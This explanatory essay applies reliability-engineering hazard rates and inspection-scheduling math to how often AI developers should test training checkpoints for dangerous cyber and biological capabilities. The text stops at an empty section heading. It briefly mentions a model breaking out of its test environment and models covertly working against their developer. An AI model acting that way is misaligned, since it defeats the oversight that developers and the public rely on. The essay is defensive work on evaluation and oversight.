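# Estimating how likely a dangerous AI capability is to emerge during training when none has yet been observed

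## What is a hazard rate, and what would it mean for an AI capability?

A hazard rate is the chance, per unit of time or use, that an event happens next, given that it has not happened yet. Engineers apply the idea to machine parts and actuaries to human lives. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the American standards institute NIST, traces its methods to nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers, who needed to set profitable rates for their customers.

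Developers of large AI models face a question of the same form. Training a model takes weeks or months, and its abilities grow along the way. Some of those abilities would be dangerous, such as breaking into well-protected computer systems unaided or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. A developer who wants to notice such an ability soon after it appears must decide how often to test. A sensible interval depends on the hazard rate, which is how likely the ability is to appear in the next stretch of training. For the most severe abilities, developers have few or no past cases from which to estimate this rate.

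### The hazard of a machine part

Take a part that either works or has failed for good, and let x be the amount of use it has had. Write F(x) for the probability that it has failed by x, and f(x) for the density of failures at x, which is the slope of F. The survival function S(x) = 1 − F(x) is the probability that the part still works after x. The hazard function is then

h(x) = f(x) / S(x)

The density f(x) describes failures among all the parts that left the factory. Dividing it by S(x) gives the failure rate among only the parts still running at x. NIST compares this rate to a speedometer reading, which applies to one instant and may change in the next. Like a speed, a hazard is a rate and not a probability, so it can be larger than 1.

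The cumulative hazard H(x) is the sum of the hazard over all the use so far, that is, the integral of h from 0 to x. Because h(x) equals minus the slope of ln S(x), and a new part works (S(0) = 1), it follows that

S(x) = exp(−H(x))

Anyone who knows the hazard at every point can therefore recover the whole distribution of failure times, as IEEE's *Hazard Function* notes. The same identity gives the number that an inspector wants. If a part has lasted to x, the probability that it fails within a further stretch d is

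1 − exp(−[H(x + d) − H(x)])

and for a short stretch this is close to h(x) × d.

NIST gives the example of a car's fuel pump whose survival function is exp(−(x/8,000)^1.5), with x in hours of use. A typical driver runs the pump for 800 hours a year, so about 30% of pumps fail within five years, or 4,000 hours. A new pump has a 3% chance of failing in its first year, while a pump that has survived five years has about a 10.5% chance of failing in its sixth. The hazard rises with age because pumps wear out. Many other products have a "bathtub" curve, with a high hazard at first, a long flat stretch, and a rise at the end. Engineers know these shapes because they have watched large numbers of similar parts fail. To estimate the hazard in the thirteenth month, they count the parts that survived twelve months and calculate the share that fails during the next month.

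The choice of x, the exposure over which we measure the hazard, needs care. For the fuel pump, x is hours of use. A taxi that runs 3,000 hours a year has the same hazard per hour as the family car at the same point in the pump's life, but nearly four times the hazard per year.

### Checkpoints, evaluations and thresholds

A developer usually trains a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of data. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed at a task. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, which engineers can load and test as they would a finished model.

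A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would raise the risk of severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, describes methods that vary widely in depth. The quickest compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model the developer already judged safe. A more thorough method tests for a specific skill that experts regard as a bottleneck to harm, such as laboratory technique. The most demanding simulates much of an attack, for example by giving novices a proxy for a dangerous biological task and comparing those who have the model with those who do not.

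A common cybersecurity test is the capture-the-flag exercise, where the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

The results matter because developers have tied them to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards when a model reaches them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a group that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in the published policies of nine out of twelve companies. OpenAI's cyber thresholds have two main levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a Critical model as one that, given suitable tools and access,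 can find previously unknown security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them, without a human directing each step. On 1 September 2026, the company designated Astra as its first model at that level.

For biology, METR quotes the threshold that Anthropic had in force in March 2025: the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's yardstick was what an attacker with funding, up to a year of time and no specialist training could achieve with the model, compared with the online resources of 2023. (The company has revised its policy several times since; version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026.)

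A hazard rate for "dangerous cyber capability" has no meaning until the developer turns such wording into a test with a fixed threshold. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI gave 15% on a virology test as an example of a threshold; expert virologists averaged 22.1%. Microsoft preferred qualitative thresholds because they leave room for judgement. Reliability engineers face the same difficulty, and NIST leaves it to the engineer and the customer to define what counts as a failure. The choice affects the hazard rate because a model reaches a lower threshold earlier.

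### Crossing, detection and harm

In this subject, "failure" means the crossing, the first point in training at which the model has the capability, whether or not a test has shown it. The word is odd because the model has become better at something, but it fits the mathematics, which requires an event that can happen only once in a given run.

Detecting a capability is a separate event from the model crossing the threshold, and it usually comes later. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, points out that a test can confirm that a model has a capability but can never prove that it lacks one. For example, OpenAI first said only that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then designated the model as Critical after gathering more evidence. Neither date is when Astra crossed the threshold. No outsider knows when that happened, and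 OpenAI may not know either.

Much of the gap comes from elicitation, the prompting, tools, fine-tuning or extra sampling that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee conceded that an earlier round of tests had involved significant under-elicitation, but argued that the risk had still been low because the model was far from the thresholds. That argument supports the conclusion that the model hadn't crossed a threshold, but it doesn't show that the test was good, and it would fail for a model close to a threshold.

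Elicitation also complicates the definition. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes GPT-4 as already proficient at reasoning in written steps before later work drew that ability out and produced the modern reasoning models. Whether GPT-4 already had those models' capabilities depends on how much elicitation counts. The workable answer is to fix an elicitation effort in advance, including any fine-tuning an attacker could afford, and to say that a checkpoint has the capability if that effort would bring it out. Otherwise a new prompt could move the crossing without any change in the model.

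Harm is a third event, and it may never follow. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assesses the likelihood of severe harm separately from capability, taking safeguards into account. A model that could help a novice build a weapon doesn't cause that harm while it stays on a secure server. Harm can also come before detection, if a developer misses the capability and releases the model. It can even occur without release. The Frontier Model Forum mentions models that act autonomously in unexpected ways, and capable adversaries who steal a model during training. This is why crossings partway through a run matter. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with High capability may not be released until its risks are sufficiently low, whereas one with Critical capability requires safeguards during development, even if no release is planned.

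### Why developers test at intervals

A hazard rate is useful mainly because developers cannot practically run thorough tests on every checkpoint. Automated benchmarks take few enough resources to run often, and some developers monitor them throughout training, but they do not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. The tests that come closer to settling this are slow. Frontier Model Forum estimates that benchmark comparisons take a few days. For a model near a threshold, searching for bottleneck skills takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first findings look worrying. Full simulations need recruited participants and so many resources that running one for every model may not be feasible.

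Part of that time goes to elicitation, which testers often improve over several rounds. Checkpoints from the middle of a run take extra work to test. An early model may perform badly on a benchmark simply because it hasn't been fine-tuned, so the developer must first fine-tune a copy to test it fairly. This takes computing power and engineers' time, for a model the developer will soon discard.

Published figures for staff time are scarce. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the research group Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months, to assess whether models covertly work against their developer. This is a different job from a capability test, so the figure gives only a rough idea of how much staff time a thorough outside assessment takes.

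### An example run

Suppose a developer is training a model with 16 times the compute of the last model it tested, and assumes that the earlier model lacks the dangerous capability. After the run matches the earlier model's compute, it has four doublings to go. The developer evaluates a checkpoint every quarter-doubling, or each time compute grows by about 19%, for a total of 16 evaluations. The first 12 evaluations, which cover three doublings, have not shown the capability. One doubling remains.

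Let x be the number of doublings since the run matched the earlier model. Then S(x) is the probability that the model has not crossed the threshold by x, and h(x) is the chance of a crossing per doubling, given none so far. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard is a constant 0.1 per doubling. The chance of no crossing during all four doublings is exp(−0.4), or 67%. If the model has not crossed by the twelfth checkpoint, it has a 2.5% chance of crossing before the thirteenth and a 9.5% chance of crossing before the end of the run.

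A hazard rate is conditional on the crossing not having happened yet. The developer knows that 12 evaluations detected no crossing, but they could have missed one. The developer also can't estimate the rate as a fuel pump maker would, by counting failures among many identical units, because it doesn't have many identical training runs.

### Choosing the exposure

The example counts exposure in doublings of compute, but a developer could count days, training steps or something else. The choice of unit changes the value of the hazard, even for the same run. If the run lasts 160 days and uses compute at a steady rate, it matches the earlier model's compute on day 10, reaches its twelfth checkpoint on day 80, and spends the second half on the one remaining doubling. The hazard per day equals the hazard per doubling times the number of doublings the run completes per day at that moment, which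 falls as the run goes on.

| Day | Compute (earlier model = 1) | A constant 0.1 per doubling, as a rate per day | A constant 0.001 per day, as a rate per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.0144 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.0072 | 0.014 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.0036 | 0.028 |
| 80 | 8 | 0.0018 | 0.055 |
| 160 | 16 | 0.0009 | 0.111 |

If the hazard per doubling is constant, the hazard per day falls by a factor of 16 between day 10 and day 160; if the hazard per day is constant, the hazard per doubling rises by the same factor. Converting from one axis to another doesn't change the cumulative hazard between two given checkpoints, but assuming a constant hazard without specifying the axis is a problem because the choice can change the estimate. In the table, the chance of a crossing in the last doubling is similar under the two assumptions (9.5% if the hazard is constant per doubling and 7.7% if it is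 constant per day), but the chance in the first doubling differs almost tenfold (9.5% and 1%).

Calendar time is useful for planning staff and safeguards, and for checking whether a test can finish in the time available. In the example, the first quarter-doubling lasts under two days, which is less than many evaluations take, while the last one lasts 25. But calendar time is a poor measure of what might produce a capability, because a model learns nothing on a day when the computers are down. Training steps, the successive updates to the model's parameters, avoid that problem. They work reasonably well within one run but are hard to compare between runs, because a step in a large model on a large batch of data uses far more computation than a step in a small model on a small batch.

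Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data. If a developer finds a method that reaches the same performance with half the computation, each hour on its machines yields twice the effective compute. The adjustment must be estimated, but it lets us compare runs that use different hardware and methods, and developers have used it themselves. The Anthropic policy discussed in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* called for a new comprehensive assessment after six months or a fourfold rise in effective compute, which is two doublings. Doublings of effective compute are therefore the default measure of exposure here. A constant hazard per doubling is an assumption that needs evidence.

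Another possible axis is the model's prediction error on text it did not see in training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes log-perplexity, a measure of this error, as a shared metric for the industry. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once OpenAI's models fell below 0.8. He stresses that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which score, so log-perplexity provides an axis for a hazard rate but not the rate itself.

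It also leaves out whatever happens after pretraining, as he acknowledges, and this is a large omission. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads the published scores as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. The post attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. On that reading, exposure measured this way barely changed while capabilities improved.

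Counting only reinforcement-learning compute would miss what pretraining contributes, but including it only in the total can hide its growth. In the example, the developer might begin reinforcement learning just after the twelfth checkpoint, when the run has used eight times the earlier model's compute. If reinforcement-learning compute then grows from one hundredth of the earlier model's total to the whole of it, it doubles more than six times, while the run's total compute grows by only about a sixth of a doubling. The developer could finish the whole phase between two scheduled checks. When a run includes substantial reinforcement learning, it is safer to keep a second count for it and to test when either count has grown enough.

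## How accurately must the hazard be known to schedule evaluations?

Testing too often wastes staff time and computing power, but a developer who tests too rarely may train for weeks on a model that has already crossed the threshold. The best schedule balances these two problems, and it depends on the hazard rate less strongly than one might expect. Reliability engineers found this for equipment whose failures stay hidden until an inspection, such as standby generators and stored missiles.

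### The inspection problem

Barlow, Hunter and Proschan set out the standard version of the problem in 1963, and Barlow and Proschan included it in their 1965 textbook on reliability. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, list the problem's assumptions. A unit starts work at x = 0 and fails at some unknown point, and only an inspection can reveal the failure. Each inspection is instantaneous, never misses a failure and has no effect on the unit. Inspections stop once one finds the failure.

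Each check costs c1, and each unit of exposure between the failure and its detection costs c2. For an AI developer, c1 covers the staff, computing power and delay that one evaluation takes, and c2 is the expected harm from training for one more doubling without knowing that the model has crossed. If the crossing happens at x, after the kth check and before the next one at x(k+1), the total cost is

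c1 (k + 1) + c2 (x(k+1) − x)

Barlow and his colleagues found the check times that minimise the average of this cost. They satisfy

x(k+1) − x(k) = [F(x(k)) − F(x(k−1))] / f(x(k)) − c1/c2

Each gap between checks follows from the one before, so the first check determines the whole schedule. Finding it takes trial and error. If the first check is too late, the gaps grow, and if it is too early, they eventually turn negative. The method also works only for some shapes of f.

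### The square-root rule

*Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (Keller, 1974) avoids the trial and error by assuming checks are frequent enough to describe with a continuous density n(x), the number of checks per doubling around x. The derivation is in Nakagawa's chapter *Inspection Policies*, from a 2005 textbook on maintenance.

Around x, the gap between checks is 1/n(x). A crossing is about equally likely to fall anywhere within a short gap, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the gap, which costs c2 / (2n(x)). By then the developer has also paid for every check up to x. Averaging over all the points where the crossing could happen gives

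C = ∫ f(x) [c1 ∫₀ˣ n(u) du + c2 / (2n(x))] dx

The developer pays for a check at x only if the model has not crossed by then, which has probability S(x). The expected cost of checking is therefore the integral of S(x) c1 n(x). Since f(x) = h(x) S(x), the whole expression becomes

C = ∫ S(x) [c1 n(x) + c2 h(x) / (2n(x))] dx

The developer can choose n(x) separately at each point, so the lowest total comes from making the bracket as small as possible everywhere. Its derivative with respect to n is c1 − c2 h / (2n²), which is zero when

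n(x) = √( c2 h(x) / (2 c1) )

At this density, the developer spends as much on checking as it loses through delay. It schedules the kth check where the integral of the density n reaches k.

Suppose c1 = 1 and c2 = 200 per doubling, so a doubling of unnoticed training past the threshold costs as much as 200 evaluations. The rule becomes n = 10√h. A hazard of 0.25 per doubling gives 5 checks per doubling, with an expected cost of 5 for checking and 5 for delay. A hazard 100 times smaller, 0.0025, gives half a check per doubling, or one every two doublings, which is the same spacing as the fourfold-compute trigger in Anthropic's earlier policy. The example run's schedule of 4 checks per doubling is right for a hazard of 0.16.

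The square-root rule's results are close to the exact ones. For a constant hazard of 0.25, the exact formula in Nakagawa's chapter gives a best gap of 0.198 doublings, and the square-root rule gives 0.2. Kaio and Osaki compared the methods for a unit whose hazard rises with age, and the square-root schedule's cost was less than 0.5% above the optimum. The check times can differ by more. In one of Nakagawa's examples, also with a rising hazard, the rule places the first check at 178 hours and the exact method places it at 206.

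Unlike the standard problem, which has no time limit, a training run ends. At one check every two doublings, the rule might place no check in the example run's last doubling. A developer should test at the end of the run even if the rule doesn't schedule a check then, since the next step may be release.

### The penalty for a wrong hazard

Now suppose the developer's estimate of the hazard is k times too high. Because of the square root, it checks √k times as often as it should. Call the best possible checking cost A, which is also the best possible delay cost. The developer now spends A√k on checking and loses A/√k through delay, where the best schedule would have cost 2A in total. The cost therefore rises by a factor of

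(√k + 1/√k) / 2

An estimate k times too low gives the same factor, with the two costs exchanged.

| Hazard wrong by a factor of | Checks too frequent or too rare by a factor of | Cost compared with the best schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.05 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 15.8 |

Errors in the two directions are equal only as ratios. If the true hazard is 0.25 and the developer schedules for 0.0025, it pays about 50.5 per doubling instead of 10. If the true hazard is 0.0025 and it schedules for 0.25, it pays 5.05 instead of 1. The underestimate wastes ten times as much, so a developer unsure between the two values should lean towards the higher one. (At a hazard of 0.25 a two-doubling gap is no longer short, and the exact formula gives a penalty of 5.4 rather than 5.05.)

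The same arithmetic applies when shopkeepers decide how much stock to order at a time, since small orders mean more deliveries and large ones cost more to store. In an example from *The Robustness Of The Basic EOQ* (Ren, 2010), the best order is 300 units, and ordering 360 raises the annual cost from $4,800 to $4,880, an increase of less than 2%.

Engineers who train large models already use the square-root rule to decide how often to save checkpoints in case hardware fails. The trade-off has the same form as in scheduling evaluations, because each save takes time and each failure destroys, on average, half an interval's work. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a training campaign on a cluster of 504 GPUs in which 23 runs ended abnormally over 1,294 hours, or one every 56 hours. A save took about 18 seconds in the main phase, which gives a best interval of 45 minutes.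 The actual interval was 133.5 minutes, which is what the rule would give for a hazard nine times too low. Lablup put the time taken by saves and lost work at 2.20% of training time, about 1.65 times the minimum. In a later phase the interval was only 1.4 times the best one, and the share of time lost was within 0.1 percentage points of the minimum.

The average loss per failure was 0.98 hours, close to half of the usual interval, so the rule's central approximation held fairly well. Individual losses were uneven because operators often stopped a run just after a save. If the failures arrived at random, 23 of them give an estimate of the hazard with a standard error of about 21%, and an error of that size would increase the total time lost by less than 1%. A developer that has observed no crossings can't estimate the hazard this way, but it can schedule evaluations with a much less precise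 estimate.

An estimate within a factor of four of the true hazard is accurate enough for scheduling, because the developer then pays at most 25% more than necessary. With the costs above, the example run's quarter-doubling schedule meets that standard for any hazard between 0.04 and 0.64. An estimate within a factor of ten is usable where evaluations are cheap, but one that could be wrong by a factor of 100 is a poor basis for a schedule.

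If a developer knows only that the hazard lies within a sixteenfold range, scheduling for the geometric mean of the endpoints limits the error in the hazard to a factor of four. *Sensitivity of the EOQ Model to Parameter Estimates* (Dobson, 1988) showed for the inventory problem that the extra cost grows as the fourth root of the uncertainty in the inputs, whether one guards against the worst case or minimises the average.

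### When harm does not grow steadily with delay

The rule assumes that each further doubling of undetected training does the same amount of harm. Some harm might come all at once, for example if a model broke out of its test environment as soon as it was able to. The expected loss from such an event is its size multiplied by the probability of crossing. The schedule of checks changes neither number, so the loss drops out of the calculation. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on a model with a trillion parameters, likewise drops the fixed loss from restarting after a failure before deriving its rule for saving checkpoints. That was harmless there because the goal was only to find a save interval. For an AI developer, the omitted loss could be the largest one, and only safeguards in place before the crossing would reduce it.

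In other cases, harm may grow for a while and then stop. Once a thief has copied a model, for instance, a further month without detection may add little. *Suboptimal Poisson checking processes with a bounded loss function* (1997) treats a loss of this kind, which rises with the delay up to a limit and then stays constant. Let d be the delay at which harm stops growing. With checks spaced g apart, where g is longer than d, the average harm from a crossing is c2 d (1 − d/(2g)), and the cost per doubling is

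h c2 d + (c1 − h c2 d²/2) / g

The square-root rule still holds if d, the time over which harm keeps growing, is longer than the gap the rule gives between tests. If d is shorter, the cost keeps falling as tests grow further apart, so the policy with the lowest cost is not to test at all. At a hazard of 0.25, testing is worthwhile if harm keeps growing for at least a fifth of a doubling, but at a hazard of 0.0025 harm must keep growing for two doublings. A wrong estimate of the hazard can therefore lead a developer to abandon testing, whereas under the original assumption it would only have changed the interval between tests.

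Harm might also accelerate as users or attackers learn to exploit the capability. If it grows with the square of the delay, the same derivation gives an evaluation density proportional to the cube root of the hazard. Underestimating the hazard is again worse than overestimating it, this time even by the same factor. An estimate 100 times too low multiplies the cost by about 7.3, while one 100 times too high multiplies it by about 3.1.

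### When nobody knows the cost of delay

The formula contains c2 and the hazard h only as a product, so an error in c2 has the same effect as the same proportional error in h. If both are four times too low, the product is 16 times too low and the cost rises by a factor of 2.1. c2 may be harder to estimate than h, because the developer must put a price on training past a dangerous threshold without noticing.

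Developers have published little that would help answer this question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies and gave each less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many of the policies' thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated limit still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses.

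A developer that follows the rule and checks every quarter-doubling must believe that the delay cost c2 times the hazard h is 32 times the cost of a check. It could believe that the hazard is 0.1 and the delay cost is 320 evaluations per doubling, or that the hazard is 0.001 and the delay cost is 32,000. An outsider can't tell which from the schedule alone.

A developer could set a risk limit instead of estimating the harm from late detection. Operators of industrial plants do this for automatic shutdown equipment. They test the equipment at intervals and limit the average probability that it is in a failed state when someone needs it. Control Global's *SIS* gives this probability as half the rate of dangerous hidden failures times the test interval. For AI, the equivalent is the average probability that the model has already crossed the capability threshold without the developer knowing.

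To keep the average chance of an unnoticed crossing at 1%, a developer must check every 0.08 doublings if the hazard is 0.25, and every 0.8 doublings if it is 0.025. The interval is now inversely proportional to the hazard rather than to its square root, so errors in the hazard matter more. If the developer schedules for the lower hazard and the higher one is true, the average chance of an unnoticed crossing is nearly 10%. Underestimating the hazard by a factor of four, which carries a 25% penalty under the square-root rule, would here mean close to four times the intended risk.

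### Whether to train at all

A decision to begin or continue a run depends on the total probability of a crossing, 1 − exp(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard over the remaining training. Over the example run's four doublings, a constant hazard of 0.0025 per doubling gives a total probability of 1%, 0.025 gives 9.5%, and 0.25 gives 63%.

Suppose the developer has no safeguards for the capability and would accept at most a 2% chance of a crossing. It should start the run if the hazard is 0.0025 but not if it is 0.025. A tenfold error in the hazard would therefore reverse the decision, whereas in a testing schedule the same error would have raised the combined burden of evaluations and delay to 74% above the minimum. Stelling and colleagues note that some of the harms that may follow, such as biological weapons made with AI help, could be irreversible and leave little chance to learn from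 mistakes.

The closer the total probability is to the developer's limit, the more accurately the hazard must be known for this decision. If the best estimate is 0.01% and the limit is 2%, even a hundredfold error would not change the decision. If the best estimate is 1%, an underestimate by slightly more than a factor of two would change it.

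## Is the emergence of a capability a random event?

A training run is more like a long, fixed calculation than like the failure of a fuel pump, which can happen years apart in two pumps from the same batch in similar cars. The developer chooses a recipe (the model's design and training settings), a body of data, and a random seed, which is a number that sets the model's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the data. A second run with identical choices would follow nearly the same path, apart from rounding differences in the hardware and any changes engineers make along the way. On this view, the point at which a capability emerges is already fixed but not yet known, so it makes no sense to give it a hazard rate, which would treat it as a matter of chance.

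### Chance and ignorance

A hazard rate can still express an assessor's uncertainty. Tjelmeland's lecture notes *Counting processes* define the rate of an event as its probability in the next short interval given the past, so assessors who know different parts of the past can assign different rates. An engineer who has watched a model's scores climb towards the threshold should assign a higher rate than an outsider who has heard only that no test has found the capability, and neither is mistaken.

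Technion's *Hazard-rate representation for Phase-Type distributions* gives a formula for a system that moves between hidden states, where state i has its own rate q(i):

h(x) = Σ q(i) × P(state i at x, given no event by x)

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is close to the threshold, where the rate is 0.5 per doubling, and an 80% chance that it is far away, where the rate is zero. The assessor's hazard is the weighted average, 0.1 per doubling, although neither state has that rate. The hazard would change to 0.5 or zero as soon as the assessor learned which state the model was in.

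The scheduling results still hold when the hazard expresses an assessor's beliefs, because the square-root rule minimises an average loss, and that average can be taken over beliefs as well as over repeated trials. But a single run provides no long-run frequency to compare the hazard with, so the assessor's probabilities can only be checked across many different forecasts. About one in ten of the stretches of training that an assessor rated at 10% should contain a crossing.

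Repeating a test is also less informative for a model than for pumps. If ten pumps survive a year, each one is a separate piece of evidence about how reliable such pumps are. Repeating one test ten times on the same checkpoint can average out random variation in the model's answers, but it adds no evidence about when the model will cross the capability threshold. For that, the developer needs a different test, a later checkpoint or another training run.

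### Sudden failures and gradual approaches

Reliability engineers model failure in two basic ways. In a shock model, failure comes without warning, as when lightning strikes a transformer. If shocks arrive at a constant rate, a part that has lasted for years is no more likely to fail soon than a new one, and inspecting it doesn't help predict when it will fail.

In a first-passage model, an event occurs when a gradually changing quantity first reaches a threshold. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (Lee and Whitmore, 2007) describes models in which an item fails when its declining strength first reaches a threshold. This strength often can't be observed directly. For an AI model, the equivalent is an ability that rises with compute until it crosses a capability threshold.

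*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives a simple example in which a score rises linearly with the logarithm of scale, so each doubling adds the same amount. Someone who knew the slope and starting point exactly would know where the crossing lies, and the hazard would be zero until then. Uncertainty about either spreads the hazard over a range of scales. Suppose an assessor of the example run describes the crossing point with a normal distribution whose mean is five doublings, one doubling after the run ends, and whose standard deviation is 1.5 doublings. The table compares this with a shock model whose constant hazard of 0.073 per doubling gives the same 25% chance of a crossing during the run.

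| Doubling | Chance of a crossing if none so far, shock model | Chance of a crossing if none so far, first-passage model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7.0% | 0.3% |
| Second | 7.0% | 1.9% |
| Third | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Fourth | 7.0% | 17.7% |

Two assessors who agree on the total risk can therefore disagree on when to test. If one doubling of unnoticed training counts as much as 200 evaluations, as assumed earlier, the best schedule under the shock model is 2.7 checks per doubling throughout. Under the first-passage model, the best schedule starts at about one check every three doublings and ends at more than five per doubling.

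Better information is also more useful in the first-passage model, because study would not reduce the risk from a true shock. If further study reduced the standard deviation to half a doubling and left the expected crossing at five doublings, the chance of a crossing during the run would fall from 25% to about 2%.

An ability can also fluctuate as it improves. A standard model of this is a Wiener process, which is a continuous random walk. *Joint Modeling of Multiple Longitudinal Biomarkers and Survival Outcomes via Threshold Regression* (2025) uses one for patients' health because it allows both improvement and decline. For example, an ability might start two units below the threshold and gain half a unit per doubling on average, with random variation that has a standard deviation of one unit over a doubling. Its hazard would be 0.29 after one doubling, 0.35 after two and 0.30 after four,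 before falling towards 0.125. It falls because the runs that still haven't crossed the threshold are increasingly the ones that had bad luck and stayed far below it. Aalen's *What Hides Behind the Data?* discusses this rise and fall as a common pattern in survival data.

### The dispute over sudden emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) seemed to provide evidence that abilities can appear suddenly. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3 models' scores on three-digit arithmetic stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested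 that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which has a similar design, later did better than chance when trained with 2.5 × 10^24 operations.

These curves have few points. The PaLM model that passed was trained with about three doublings more compute than the next smaller model in the comparison. The crossing is therefore interval-censored, meaning we know only that it happened somewhere within those three doublings. In the example run, that range would cover 12 checkpoints. The ability could have appeared within a single quarter-doubling of compute or grown over all 12.

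*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring method had produced many of the jumps. Suppose the chance p of getting each token (a fragment of text, such as a digit) right rises smoothly with scale. If an answer has L tokens and earns a point only when all are right, accuracy is roughly p^L. With five tokens, accuracy is 3% at p = 0.5, 33% at 0.8 and 77% at 0.95. At p = 0.3, the model answers about one question in 400 correctly, so it will usually score zero on a 100-question test.

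Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps became gradual improvements. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. They tried switching measures on these tests for only one family of models, LaMDA, on multiple-choice tasks. Those jumps vanished, but this doesn't show that all the others would. They said they were not ruling out real emergence.

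Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, prediction error fell as small models got larger, even while their accuracy stayed near chance. But they noted that this improvement didn't explain why accuracy later jumped or predict the scale at which it would.

Later work has found some jumps that still appear when the measure is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) evaluates checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams using accuracy, the probability given to the right answer, and the squared error of the probabilities. All three improved markedly only after the model's pretraining loss, its average prediction error, fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous statistics, such as word length and vocabulary.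 These statistics describe text produced by small models, so they are weak evidence about useful skills. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

For a dangerous capability, an all-or-nothing score may be the right one. An attack with 20 steps that must all succeed has a 12% chance of working if each step succeeds 90% of the time, and an 82% chance if each succeeds 99% of the time. An attacker can therefore do much more even though the underlying skill rose smoothly. A developer should forecast with the smooth measure, such as the success rate per step, and set the threshold on the outcome that matters, such as whether the whole attack succeeds.

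### Skills learned in discrete units

A capability can emerge suddenly without emerging at random. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that a model learns indivisible skills, or quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. They rank the skills by how often they are needed to predict the training data and assume that the kth skill has a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1). If a model has learned the first n skills, its remaining error is the total frequency of the rest, which is proportional to n^−α. The average error therefore falls along a smooth curve even though the model learns each skill suddenly.

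"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested its idea on a toy problem with 500 subtasks. For each subtask, a small network had to work out whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. Error on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different points for different subtasks, while the overall error declined smoothly. The evidence from real language models was more mixed. Across models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, error on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes, as if many skills contributed.

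Michaud and colleagues assume that the number of training steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. If so, a skill that appears half as often takes twice as many steps to learn. Nothing about this is random, so the hazard would come entirely from the assessor's uncertainty about the frequency. An assessor who knows the frequency of a dangerous skill only to within a factor of 16 would be unsure of the crossing by four doublings of training steps, which is the length of the entire example run.

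The assumption about training steps is also the weaker part of the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model usually predicts a slower fall in error with training steps than researchers observe. Research has continued on the more general idea: *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites recent work that separates a language model's error by groups of examples and finds breakthroughs that the average conceals. (Michaud and colleagues mention an earlier case, induction heads, which are circuits that copy repeated patterns and form abruptly during training.)

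### Runs that differ only in their seed

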